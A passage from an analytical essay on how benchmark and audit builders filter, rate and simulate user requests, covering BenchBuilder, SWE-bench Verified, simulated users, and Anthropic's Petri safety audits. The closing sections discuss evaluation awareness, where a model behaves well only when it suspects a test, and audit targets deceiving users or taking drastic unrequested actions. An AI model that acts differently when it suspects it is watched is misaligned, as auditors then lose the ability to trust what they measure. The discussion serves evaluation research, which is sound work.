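Greetings and overused prompts explain only a small part of BenchBuilder's cuts. In the sample of 75,000 prompts, 82.1% fell below the threshold of six qualities out of seven, but only 4.6% had none. The other 77.5% had one to five. Many of these must be clear, sincere questions, like "what is cake", one of Li, Chiang and Dunlap's examples.

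### Why filtered prompts rank models better

The builders had a good reason to discard clear questions as well as noise. If two models both answer a simple question well, such as one about cake, a judge's preference between their answers is nearly random, and a benchmark full of such questions needs many items to tell the models apart. Li, Chiang and colleagues sampled 50 prompts at each score, compared several pairs of models, and found that the stronger model's advantage grew as the score rose.

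They also ran BenchBuilder on 150,000 WildChat queries and took 250 prompts from the highest-scoring topics, which they named Wild-Hard-Auto. They compared this set with 250 random WildChat prompts. Separability is the share of model pairs that a benchmark can tell apart, meaning that their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Rank correlation compares the benchmark's ordering of the models with the ordering from Chatbot Arena votes, and is 100% when the two are identical.

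| | Wild-Hard-Auto | 250 random WildChat prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | 86.7% | 75.6% |
| Rank correlation with human preference | 91.5% | 45.5% |

The separability figures are consistent with a test of ten models, which form 45 pairs, because 39 and 34 pairs out of 45 give exactly these percentages. If so, filtering separated five more pairs, a modest gain. The improvement in ranking is much larger, and it held up on other data. Arena-Hard-Auto had a rank correlation of 94.7%, compared with 64.7% and 72.5% for two random sets of 500 Arena prompts.

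A larger sample can partly substitute for filtering. Chatbot Arena's ranking used more than 10,000 prompts per model and separated 85.8% of pairs among 20 models. Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87.4% of pairs among the same models with 500 prompts, at a cost of about $20 per model. Much of the benefit of filtering is therefore a smaller, less expensive evaluation, which matters to a developer who wants to compare a new version of a model every few days.

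### Rankings and failure rates

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, so a high one doesn't show that the failure rates are right.

*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (Gupta, Ross and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for multiple-choice tests rather than chat logs. The method removes questions that seven strong models all answer correctly with high confidence, questions that the models can answer from the options alone, and half of every group of closely similar questions. It cut ARC, a test of science questions, from 3,530 items to 1,097. The best model, Qwen2-72B, failed 17.0% of the remaining questions, compared with 6.1% of the full set. The ranking of the 11 models tested stayed the same, except that the bottom two swapped places.

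Gupta and colleagues kept a random tenth of the easy questions, so reweighting can restore their share. Before the main steps, they had entirely removed what they call anomalous subsets, groups of questions "significantly different in form from the rest of the dataset", so reweighting can't restore those. Their example is MMLU's questions about moral scenarios. They argue that such questions are often low in quality and hard to interpret alongside the others.

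WildBench and BenchBuilder remove easy prompts as well as garbled or peculiar ones, and these cuts can push the measured failure rate in opposite directions. A set can then look tougher than real use and still contain almost nothing from unusual users, as in this invented example:

| | Share of real use | Failure rate | Share the filter keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, easy | 50% | 0.5% | 5% |
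| Ordinary, hard | 45% | 10% | 40% |
| Unusual | 5% | 20% | 1% |

Only about one item in 400 in the benchmark is unusual, so the measured failure rate barely changes when the model gets worse at unusual requests. If the model failed on 40% of those requests instead of 20%, the true failure rate would rise by one percentage point, but the measured rate would rise by only 0.05 points. The benchmark still looks conservative, because its measured failure rate of 8.9% is higher than the true rate of 5.8%.

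LMSYS says that developers generally use such benchmarks for choosing between models, "not ground truth certification of performance". Arena-Hard-Auto scores show how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of an early version of GPT-4. The benchmark doesn't report failure rates, and a model can win the comparison with a wrong answer.

The human ranking that a benchmark is compared with may also come from filtered prompts. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between WildBench and Chatbot Arena, but they compared only six leading models and used Arena's ranking for hard English prompts. A prompt counts as hard if it has at least six of BenchBuilder's seven qualities, and about 20% of prompts do, according to Li, Chiang and Dunlap. The correlation therefore gives no direct evidence about the other 80% of prompts.

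Those other prompts can change the ranking. When Li, Chiang and Dunlap introduced the hard category, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, ranked about level with the early GPT-4 on all English prompts but much lower on hard ones. The hard-prompt ranking is more useful to a company choosing a model for difficult technical work, while the ranking on all English prompts is closer to what customers of a general chatbot will experience.

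### Similar rules in benchmarks from 2026

Builders have since changed many of WildBench's rules, sometimes reversing them, but they still tend to remove requests that are short, vague or obscure.

In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise WildBench because more than 70% of its items have a single turn and because it selects for difficulty. Their own benchmark, EXPECTBENCH, takes WildChat conversations of 3 to 15 turns, leaves out coding and mathematics, and accepts the ten most common languages. Yet it uses the same length limits as WildBench, 10 and 3,000 tokens, this time to exclude "underspecified or unusually verbose prompts". It also requires a logged reply of at least 450 tokens, on the theory that a good prompt gets a substantial answer. The tablets question needs only a few sentences in reply, so it would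 probably fail this rule as well.

The benchmark uses later messages in a conversation to work out what the user wanted from the first reply, then marks new replies to the opening message against those wishes. The researchers discard wishes that are vague or ambiguous. Even if the newsreader conversation fitted within 15 turns, the message about the tie could be used only as a marking criterion, and it would probably be discarded as too unclear.

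The MiroMind Team's *MiroEval* (2026) tests systems that search the web and write research reports. For one part of the benchmark, a model generated 180 questions from current news and patterns in user queries. The team ran each question through a web search and required at least three results from at least two sites, to remove questions that were "too niche or ambiguous". This eliminated 28 questions. None came from real users, but the rule removes the subjects with the least web material for a research system to use. Later filters and a manual selection cut the remaining 152 questions to 35.

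The benchmark's other 65 questions follow patterns in real queries from internal testing. To protect privacy, the team rewrote each of them so that none of the original wording remained. Systems scored lower on these questions than on the generated ones, but their ranking stayed stable. SMART filtering also changed scores much more than rankings.

*Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models build web pages. About half of its 1,000 requests come from real users, and the researchers value these for their colloquial phrasing and "incomplete specifications". But an AI judge checked every candidate request against criteria including clear intent and logical completeness. One of the two main reasons it rejected real requests was that they were a single phrase with no further definition. Human experts could also remove requests that were clear and safe but "operationally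 trivial". A web designer would ask a customer who sent a single phrase what they had in mind, and a benchmark without such requests can't show whether a model would do the same.

These builders have a practical defence, since nobody can check a finished web page against a request that doesn't say what the page is for. Yang and colleagues also corrected a language imbalance that WildBench made worse. They divided their set about equally among Chinese, English and a group of six other languages, although Chinese and English dominated the original requests.

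*EUDAIMONIA* tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example through flattery or by posing as human. The researchers used AI judges to search WildChat for opening messages that had drawn such replies from ChatGPT. They also used a domain filter to keep only "English chitchat", because they wanted everyday personal exchanges rather than long role-playing requests. This left 1,047 candidates, and 322 after they removed duplicates and checked the messages manually.

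The researchers added 647 rewritten messages that had passed a naturalness filter. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked each rewrite alongside three messages from the target set by how likely a human was to have written it, and rejected the rewrite if it came last. Human annotators then saw pairs of real and rewritten messages and tried to pick the real one. They were right 29% of the time when the rewrite had passed the filter and 36% when it had failed, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Even the rejected rewrites seemed natural to people, so the filter can't have done much to make the set more convincing.

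Grok-4.7 had the lowest violation rate of the 26 models tested, at 13.8% of checks. A message entered the set only if it had already led some model to break a rule, so this figure doesn't measure how often Grok-4.7's everyday replies break one.

The benchmark also has 229 longer conversations, which have higher violation rates than the opening messages. *EUDAIMONIA* cites several reports that harmful social behaviour becomes more common as a conversation goes on. But its longer conversations stop at five turns, the same limit as WildBench's, so this set also leaves out very long conversations, such as the two-hour discussion of the newsreader's tie.

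## Human annotators and AI judges of plausibility

Unlike a length limit, a plausibility rating depends on who applies it. Human and language model raters can judge only from the people and texts familiar to them, so they can give low scores to requests that are common among people unfamiliar to them.

### What builders ask raters

Builders often mix plausibility with other criteria. *ArtifactsBench* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,825 requests for web pages, games and other interactive graphics. Its builders had a model score candidate requests from 1 to 10 on quality, creativity, relevance, completeness and privacy, then average the five scores. The quality score depends partly on whether a request has a "clear logical structure", and the relevance score partly on its practical value. A muddled request from someone with a practical need could therefore lose points for quality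 and regain some for relevance. Experts also rewrote the requests for clarity and completeness, so a muddled request that passed would probably have been reworded before any model was tested on it.

Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) used a prompt in *PiKa* that deals with realism more directly. The rater had to consider whether a task is feasible, whether it makes sense, whether its assumptions are reasonable, whether it contradicts itself, and "Would someone actually need this in practice?" All five criteria go into one number, so a low score could mean that a task is impossible or merely that the rater can't imagine anyone wanting it. The researchers used the scores to describe their set of 30,000 training examples, so the scores didn't decide which requests any model was tested on.

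GPT-4o wrote PiKa's requests and also rated their realism, giving them an average of 8.98 out of 10. One published example, which reads like an essay assignment, calls for an "in-depth analysis" of non-lethal whale research, with sections on ethics, Japanese whaling and the International Whaling Commission. GPT-4o's high ratings are weak evidence that many people write such requests.

Human raters can apply equally odd standards. *SearchArt* (Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team, 2026) is a collection of questions mainly for training search assistants. For part of it, the builders put an assistant online and collected its users' questions. Annotators then kept questions phrased in the way that users "naturally express such needs". Since users had typed all of these questions, the criterion could only remove real phrasing that the annotators found unnatural. The annotators also kept only questions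 whose askers had been satisfied with the answer. In an evaluation set, that rule would select against failures and so lower the measured failure rate.

The SearchArt team gave the surviving questions to a model as examples and had it generate more. Annotators then removed generated questions with "implausible or contrived constraints". This second filter is easier to defend, because no user had sent the generated questions. But the annotators had already filtered the examples for naturalness, so the model had fewer odd but genuine questions to imitate.

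### Why plausibility tracks familiarity

None of these instructions specifies how many people must want something for it to count as realistic. Taken literally, "someone" means one person, so almost any coherent request would pass. If a service has 100 million users, a request that only one user in a million would ever make still comes from 100 people. A rater is unlikely to know any of them, and probably answers the easier question of how much the request resembles others the rater has seen.

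Studies of how people rate answers give indirect support for this. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, studied human preference data, in which annotators compare or score answers from language models. Even when two answers were equally correct, annotators tended to favour the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias, and they model an annotator's score as:

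score = true quality + α × log(probability of the answer)

If α is positive, an answer half as probable as another of equal quality scores 0.69 × α lower. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model trained to predict these scores perfectly would also learn the bias, and that collecting more of the same data doesn't remove it, as in Meng's Big Data Paradox.

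Language models that act as judges show a similar preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examined judges that favour answers from their own model family. Those answers were much more predictable to the judges, which assigned each token an average probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for answers from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated preference for the judge's own family by 61%. The researchers leave open whether predictability causes the preference, because answers from the same family could be both easier to predict and better.

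According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), earlier work found that AI judges seem to prefer their own writing because they prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself finds that the later training that turns a base model into an assistant makes the model's writing more predictable but barely changes what it prefers as a judge. A builder therefore can't count on avoiding this preference by choosing a judge with less of that training.

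All these studies concern answers, and a judge may treat requests differently. If judges also prefer predictable text in requests, they would rate the tablets message ("Forgeted tablet morning, now take two?") lower, because its spelling and missing words make it hard to predict, and rate PiKa's whale essay higher.

Predictability is still a useful warning sign. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* also notes that making a model's output more random is only weakly linked to how novel people find it and more strongly linked to incoherence. The quality of generated text falls when the text is either very probable or very improbable. A filter that rejects improbable text may therefore work well on model-generated candidates, since the improbable ones are often broken. It is riskier for human messages, because people don't normally write the most probable sentence.

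### Annotator agreement on ImageNet

The clearest measurement of how an annotator threshold changes a score is several years old and comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a collection of photographs labelled with the objects they show. Its builders gathered candidates from image searches and asked paid annotators to pick those that matched a label, such as "throne". A picture entered the test set only if a convincing majority picked it.

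In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated this process with new photographs from Flickr. At least ten annotators judged each picture, and the researchers recorded its selection frequency, the share of annotators who picked it. They then built three test sets of 10,000 pictures from the same pool. For the first, they tried to match the selection frequencies of the original ImageNet pictures. For the second, they required a frequency of at least 0.7, and for the third, they took the ten most frequently selected pictures for each label. They checked all three sets by hand and removed pictures with incorrect labels.

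| How the researchers chose pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest for each label | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Changing the selection rule moved average accuracy by about 14 points, although every set contained correctly labelled pictures that most annotators recognised. Nearly all the neural networks tested fell within an accuracy range of the same width. The models' ranking hardly changed between the original set and the matched one, so the filter again affected scores much more than rankings.

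The models failed more often on pictures that fewer annotators picked, so acceptance and failure were negatively correlated in the covariance identity. Some of those pictures were probably ambiguous, so part of the gain from a stricter threshold may come from removing bad items. In a small check on CIFAR-10, another image collection, people did about as well on the new pictures that were hardest for models as on the original pictures. This suggests that a picture can be hard for a model without being unclear.

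ImageNet is only an analogy for plausibility ratings. Its annotators judged whether a picture showed a throne, which has a fairly definite answer, and didn't have to guess whether anyone would take such a picture.

### How much of the drop was an artefact

The drop of nearly 12 points on the matched set was puzzling because its pictures were supposed to be as recognisable as the originals. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to chance in the annotators' votes.

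They explain the problem with coins. Suppose one pile holds rigged coins that always land heads, another holds fair coins, and every coin is flipped ten times. About one fair coin in a thousand will land heads all ten times. Those coins have the same record as the rigged ones and would be matched with them, but they will land heads only half the time from then on. Similarly, the Flickr pool contained many pictures that were hard to recognise. Some of them happened to get generous annotators and entered the new set as matches for pictures that really were easier to recognise.

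Engstrom and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model of the process. If n annotators judge each picture, the selected set behaves like a mixture of the intended set and the unfiltered pool:

share from the intended set = n / (n + k)

The number k depends on how much recognisability varies within the pool. If k = 4, for example, ten annotators give a set that is 71% as intended and 29% like the unfiltered pool. With forty annotators, the set is 91% as intended.

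The researchers then collected new votes from 40 annotators per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the ones meant to match them. After correcting for this gap and the remaining noise, the researchers estimated that the difference in recognisability accounted for 8.1 points of the 11.7-point drop, leaving only 3.6 points (±1.5) unexplained.

The apparent match between the two sets was therefore the artefact. The reanalysis strengthens the link between agreement and accuracy, because a 4.5-point difference in average agreement went with a difference of about 8 points in accuracy.

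The same noise affects any filter that relies on a few raters. Suppose half of all raters would find a request plausible, and the builder keeps requests that at least two of three raters accept. The request has an even chance of passing, depending on who happens to rate it. The builder also can't use the same three ratings to estimate how plausible the surviving requests are, because those ratings are too favourable on average. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five annotators per picture, those annotators' votes overstated the selected pictures' true frequency by 2 to 3 points.

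### Stricter limits on altered text

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined TextFooler, a program that generates adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. TextFooler replaces words in a text with near-synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. For film reviews, it succeeded when a classifier that had correctly called a review positive now called it negative, or the reverse.

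TextFooler was supposed to preserve meaning, but often failed. In one review, it changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier labeled the new version negative, as many readers would. When human judges rated whether altered reviews kept their meaning, the average was 3.28 on a scale where 4 meant "agree".

The researchers used human ratings to set stricter limits on how far a replacement word, and the sentence as a whole, could differ from the original. They also added a grammar checker, then removed each limit in turn to measure its effect. The table shows the share of texts for which the program found a successful alteration, in Yelp business reviews and two sets of film reviews, IMDB and MR.

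| Limits on the alterations | Yelp | IMDB | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original limits | 93.2% | 85.0% | 86.6% |
| All stricter limits | 5.3% | 13.9% | 10.6% |
| Without the stricter limit on words | 74.6% | 87.1% | 52.9% |
| Without the stricter limit on sentences | 22.9% | 45.0% | 28.7% |
| Without the grammar check | 5.8% | 15.0% | 11.6% |

The limits on meaning caused nearly all of this drop in the success rate, and they removed many cases in which the model hadn't clearly made a mistake. The drop is therefore weaker evidence of a filter hiding failures than it first appears. The grammar check, which is closest to a naturalness filter, lowered the success rate by only about one point. It may have had little left to remove, since few ungrammatical alterations would pass the other limits. Either way, the results from Morris and colleagues support checking that items are valid more than they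 support the case against filtering.

People can alter a text to make a classifier fail while preserving the text's sentiment and naturalness. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), human participants succeeded 49% of the time under both requirements, and more often without them.

A comparison on newer chat models suggests that naturalness can matter more when the alteration leaves the task intact. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, built a benchmark of 407 questions in which the user mentions their sex, race or religion. In one question, a parent wants a script for school meetings because a teacher asked them to repeat themselves. One model's script for a white parent offered to rephrase or slow down, while its script for a Hispanic parent included asking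 for an interpreter.

The researchers considered some explicit statements, such as "I am a Hispanic person", unnatural. They made a second version of every question that replaced these statements with names associated with each group. Measured bias was about 40% lower on average with names. A builder who kept only the second version because its phrasing was more natural would report considerably less bias. Part of the drop may occur because a name is a weaker clue to someone's identity, and the model may miss it. But some people state their race or religion outright, and the test with names doesn't measure how models treat them.

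### Screening out broken items

Annotators also catch items that are broken for everyone. SWE-bench gives a model a real software problem and uses hidden tests to check whether its solution works. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers examine 1,699 of these tasks, three to a task. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear problem descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for these and other faults and published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

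GPT-4o solved 16% of the tasks in the original benchmark and 33.2% of those in the screened version. OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so a shift towards easier tasks doesn't fully explain the increase. Much of the original failure rate therefore seems to have come from the benchmark rather than the model.

The two main reasons for rejection deserve different treatment. A test that rejects correct work is a fault in the marking, and users lose nothing when it is removed. But the unclear descriptions were real reports by developers, often written for colleagues who already knew the code. Removing them makes the marks fairer but the set less like the requests a coding assistant receives. A later section covers how models perform on vaguer coding requests.

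OpenAI cautiously used the most severe of the three developers' ratings for each task. If each developer independently had a 20% chance of wrongly flagging a sound task, this rule would reject 49% of sound tasks. A builder with plenty of candidates can accept that loss if the wrongly rejected tasks are a random selection, but not if they come mainly from one group of users.

Even this screening missed many tasks with flawed tests. In early 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. It had audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests. It also found signs that models had seen solutions during training. The audited tasks were not a random sample, so the share of flawed tasks in the whole set is probably lower.

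Incorrect answers are common in other test sets too. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used sets. Software flagged suspicious labels, and people then checked them. Only about half of the flagged labels were wrong, so discarding every flagged item would have removed about one sound item for every flawed one, much as Cho and Lee's filter did.

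### Telling an invalid request from an unfamiliar one

Votes alone can't separate invalid requests from unfamiliar ones. Suppose one rater in ten recognises a kind of request and the others think nobody would send it. With three raters chosen at random, the request has a 27% chance of getting at least one vote and a 2.8% chance of getting a majority. A nonsensical request that one careless rater in ten accepts has the same chances. To tell the two apart, the builder has to find out why the rater accepted the request.

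One way is to ask the rater what the user wants and what a good answer would contain. A careless rater probably can't say, but someone who recognises the request can, and another person with similar knowledge should give a similar account. The tablets message would pass this test with a pharmacist, who would know that the right advice depends on the drug.

The SearchArt team used a version of this method with models in place of experts. A model first tried to answer each question from memory, and the team kept the questions it always got wrong. The model then tried those questions again with search tools. If it still failed every time, the question might be very hard or invalid, so the team gave it to a stronger model and kept it if that model reached the expected answer at least once.

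This procedure tests whether a question has a findable answer, not whether it sounds natural. But it discards valid questions that the stronger model can't solve. If that model solves a question one time in ten, it will fail five attempts in a row 59% of the time. An evaluation set built this way would lose many of the requests that the best models fail most often. Human experts can check those requests, but they cost more.

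For vague requests, a builder can look for several acceptable answers. *ArtifactsBench* removed requests that proved underspecified when models tried to solve them, but preferred requests that allowed several solutions, as long as a marker could check each one. A builder could apply this to the tablets message by accepting either a question about which drug the person takes or safe general advice. The message could then be marked without being reworded.

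For messages like the one about the newsreader's tie, raters need to see the earlier conversation or an accurate summary of it. If a message is still unclear with its full context, that is much better evidence that nobody could grade an answer to it.

Builders can skip plausibility ratings for logged messages once they have ruled out automated traffic. If the wardrobe message came from a log, no one would have to judge whether a person would want the moths' minutes at a funeral. Ratings are more useful for requests that a model or researcher made up.

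Disagreement between raters is also informative, but an average hides it. Suppose ten raters score a request's plausibility from 1 to 10. If three give it 9 and seven give it 2, the average is 4.1, about the same as if all ten had given it 4. With a cut-off of 5, the builder rejects the request in both cases. In the first case, though, it would be worth checking whether the three share something, such as a second language or experience of caring for a psychotic relative. Collecting more ratings should make the split disappear if it is only noise, and will make it clearer if it reflects the raters' backgrounds.

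Builders can see such splits only if their raters have different backgrounds. Staab and colleagues collected about 900 questions for their bias benchmark and removed more than half themselves, for reasons that included bad syntax and close similarity to other questions. They acknowledge that the benchmark reflects a Western, US-English context, including its annotators' background. Reviewers who share a background may agree closely on which questions look wrong, so high agreement would be weak evidence that the rejected questions were invalid.

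Adding more raters is an expensive way to find someone who would recognise an unusual request. If one person in ten would recognise it, a builder needs 29 randomly chosen raters for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in a thousand would, the builder needs nearly 3,000. Recruiting a few people from the relevant group is much cheaper, but the builder first has to suspect that the group exists.

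## Simulated users and realism filters in safety audits

In a test with many turns, the user's later messages depend on what the tested model says, so evaluators can't write them in advance. They usually have a second language model play the user. If this simulated user almost never writes like a certain kind of person, that person's messages have almost no chance of being included, even though no rater or filter has rejected them.

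### Why simulated users are cooperative and articulate

Most simulated users are assistant models told to behave like a person. Developers train these models to be helpful and write complete, well-organised answers. Real users often type as little as they can, reveal what they want in pieces, and leave without saying so.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested how far an instruction can override that training. In one test, GPT-4o played a user who had asked a multiple-choice question. When the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked for the answer, GPT-4o tried to answer its own question 61% of the time. Assistant models playing users also rarely ended a conversation where the real user had. A detector of AI-written text gave real users' messages a 90% chance of being human on average, but gave the assistant models' messages only 0% to 3%, even though the models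 had been told to write short messages with occasional typos.

The researchers also trained a model, UserLM-8b, on the users' side of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. As the assistant on coding and maths problems, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Some of this gap probably reflects difficulties that real users cause. But UserLM-8b also often added demands that weren't part of the task, such as a ban on certain built-in functions, so the lower score isn't necessarily more accurate.

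### Comparisons with real people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people playing customers on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, which tests customer service agents for an airline and a shop. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones by giving the simulated users the tasks from 1,000 real chatbot conversations.

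*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) draws on 2,790 sales conversations between an AI agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in a conversation, a simulator wrote the customer's next message, so the real and simulated messages followed the same text.

| | Real people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages (Zhou and colleagues) | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
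| Polite messages (Zhou and colleagues) | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Agent's success rate (Zhou and colleagues) | 63.6% | up to 77.8% |
| User's words per conversation (Liu and colleagues) | 150 | 309 to 2,102 (assistant models) |
| Resistance from customers who never bought (Chen) | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Deliberation by customers who never bought (Chen) | 21.9% | 40.1% |

In *TRACER* (2026), a study of simulated customers, Gemini and Doubao models were judged non-human in 93.8% to 98.8% of cases, partly because their text lacked human imperfections such as typos and unfinished sentences. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) describes a "Utopian Tendency" in simulated customers, who stay polite when service fails, while real customers are direct and often confrontational.

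Typos are the easiest of these differences to fix. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, one version of GPT-5.2 had about the same error rate as real users but wrote more than four times as many words. Behaviour is harder to change. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks with a prompt based on their findings. Some of its habits became more like those of real people, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

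Zhou and colleagues also tested UserLM-8b and three other models trained to imitate people. Agents succeeded less often with these models than with real people, which the researchers attribute to the models' difficulty following complex role-play instructions. An evaluator who replaces an easy simulated user with one that follows its instructions poorly may therefore underestimate an agent instead of overestimating it.

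### Which people simulators misrepresent

Chen found that a simulator's errors differed between buyers and non-buyers, so evaluators could not apply a single correction to everyone. On a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy, the simulator placed eventual buyers 0.09 steps too close to a purchase and non-buyers 0.40 steps too close. Telling the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or unresponsive cut the average error to about a fifth of its original size. The gap between the two groups barely changed, because the simulator acted less interested when playing either group, which made its buyers too reluctant.

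Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared groups defined by dialect. They chose 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks by difficulty, measured as a GPT-4o agent's success rate over five runs with a simulated user. They took three tasks at each rate from 0% to 100% in steps of 20, so the average success rate with simulated users was 50% by design. The same agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white American speakers of Standard American English, almost matching the simulated average, but only 39.4% of the time with Black American speakers of African American Vernacular English.

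Errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so the researchers also measured the typical gap between simulated and real success at each difficulty level. It was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Simulation can also understate the agent's success. On tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. Chance probably explains part of this, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

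African American Vernacular English has many speakers and is well documented. Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for people with psychosis or people who write only a few words of English, and there is little reason to expect simulators to represent either group better.

### Simulated users who know too much

Newer simulators sometimes push back against the assistant. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, used WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each. In a smaller sample, Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back after half of all challenges.

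Luna's pushback depended more on whether the assistant was right than real users' pushback did. When the assistant endorsed a claim that an AI judge considered false, Luna objected 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for real users. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant partly agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong. In a sample of 20 such conversations, Luna corrected a claim made by the user it was playing in ten, and no real user corrected their own claim.

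This is a serious problem for testing how models treat people with false beliefs. Suppose an evaluator wants to know what happens when a model agrees that the newsreader's blue tie is a signal. A real believer would probably carry on, perhaps with more confidence. A simulator with Luna's habit might point out that newsreaders wear many ties, and the conversation would recover without any help from the tested model. When Huang told Luna to use only what the user had shown they knew, Luna's rate of objecting when the model endorsed false claims fell from 56.6% to 41.3% in the sample tested, still far above the rate among real users.

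### How a Petri audit works

Safety audits use simulated users to look for behaviour that ordinary requests seldom provoke, such as deceiving a user or acting without permission. Petri, an open-source program that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates these audits with three models:

- The auditor receives a seed instruction, which describes a situation and the behaviour to look for. It writes the user's messages, any background instructions from the company supposedly deploying the model, and the results of any tools the tested model tries to use.
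- The target is the model under test. It sees only what the auditor sends.
- The judge reads the finished transcript and scores it for traits such as deception or cooperation with misuse.

The auditor's task is harder than an ordinary simulated user's because it has to invent a whole workplace and steer the conversation towards a particular temptation. It makes mistakes that wouldn't occur in a real setting, such as having a file's contents change between readings. It may also have the user say something only a tester would say.

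These slips matter because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer in an audit than it is in use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced two remedies. A realism filter, which is a language model with written instructions, checks every turn the auditor drafts and sends back any that seems too implausible for a rewrite before the target sees it. Researchers also revised the seed instructions by hand, adding specific names and places, making opportunities to misbehave subtler, and placing them later.

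### Cues from the task and cues from the environment

Some cues can't be removed without destroying the test. An audit of whether a model will misuse confidential files has to give it confidential files, however suspicious that looks. Anthropic calls these cues task-driven and tries to keep them. The filter should remove environment-driven cues, which come from the way the auditor carries out the scenario. These include inconsistent tool results, obviously planted temptations and "implausible user behavior".

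An odd user can fall on either side of this line, depending on the seed instruction. If the seed asks for a user who believes that a newsreader is sending signals, the belief is part of the task. In an audit about privacy or refunds, the same belief is an unexplained peculiarity that the filter could reasonably remove. Even when the seed specifies the belief, it probably doesn't specify sentences as hard to follow as "do I answer tonight or wait til the sign off", so the filter might trigger a rewrite that keeps the delusion but makes the user more lucid.

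Rewriting a request is harder to notice than rejecting it. When a builder rejects a request, the set gets smaller, and someone may ask what is missing. A rewritten audit still appears in the results under the same seed, but the simulated user is more ordinary.

A realism filter does not necessarily work against every unusual user. It may well accept the misspelled tablets message, because auditors usually err by writing too neatly. It is more likely to reject the request for the moths' minutes, which could look like something a tester made up. Anthropic acknowledges that the line between the two kinds of cue is not always clear and that the filter sometimes intervenes too often or too rarely, but gives no error rates.

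### What the realism filter achieved

Anthropic tested both remedies on ten target models. On Claude models, the two together reduced spoken evaluation awareness, in which the model says it might be in a test, by a median of 47.3%. The revised seeds alone reduced it by 21.7%, and the filter alone by 37.2%. The researchers expected that unspoken awareness fell too, but had no firm evidence of how much.

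For most targets, the rate of misaligned behaviour stayed about the same. Several models showed less unprompted initiative, meaning drastic actions that nobody had asked for. After reading transcripts, the researchers concluded that the likely reason was that some models never noticed the temptation, which the revised audits introduced late and buried in routine material.

A lower rate of bad behaviour therefore doesn't show that a model is less prone to it. Suppose a model acts drastically in 20% of the audits in which it notices a reason to. If it notices the reason every time, the measured rate is 20%. Now suppose a more realistic audit makes the model less likely to suspect a test, so it acts drastically in 30% of the cases where it notices the reason, but it notices the reason only 60% of the time. The measured rate falls to 18%. An unchanged or falling rate can hide worse behaviour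 when the model doesn't suspect a test.

### Realism win rate

Stated suspicion is an incomplete measure, because a model may suspect a test without saying so. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) instead compared transcripts in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. A judge model sees one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and picks the more realistic one. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the audit. A rate of 50% means the judge can't tell audit transcripts from real ones.

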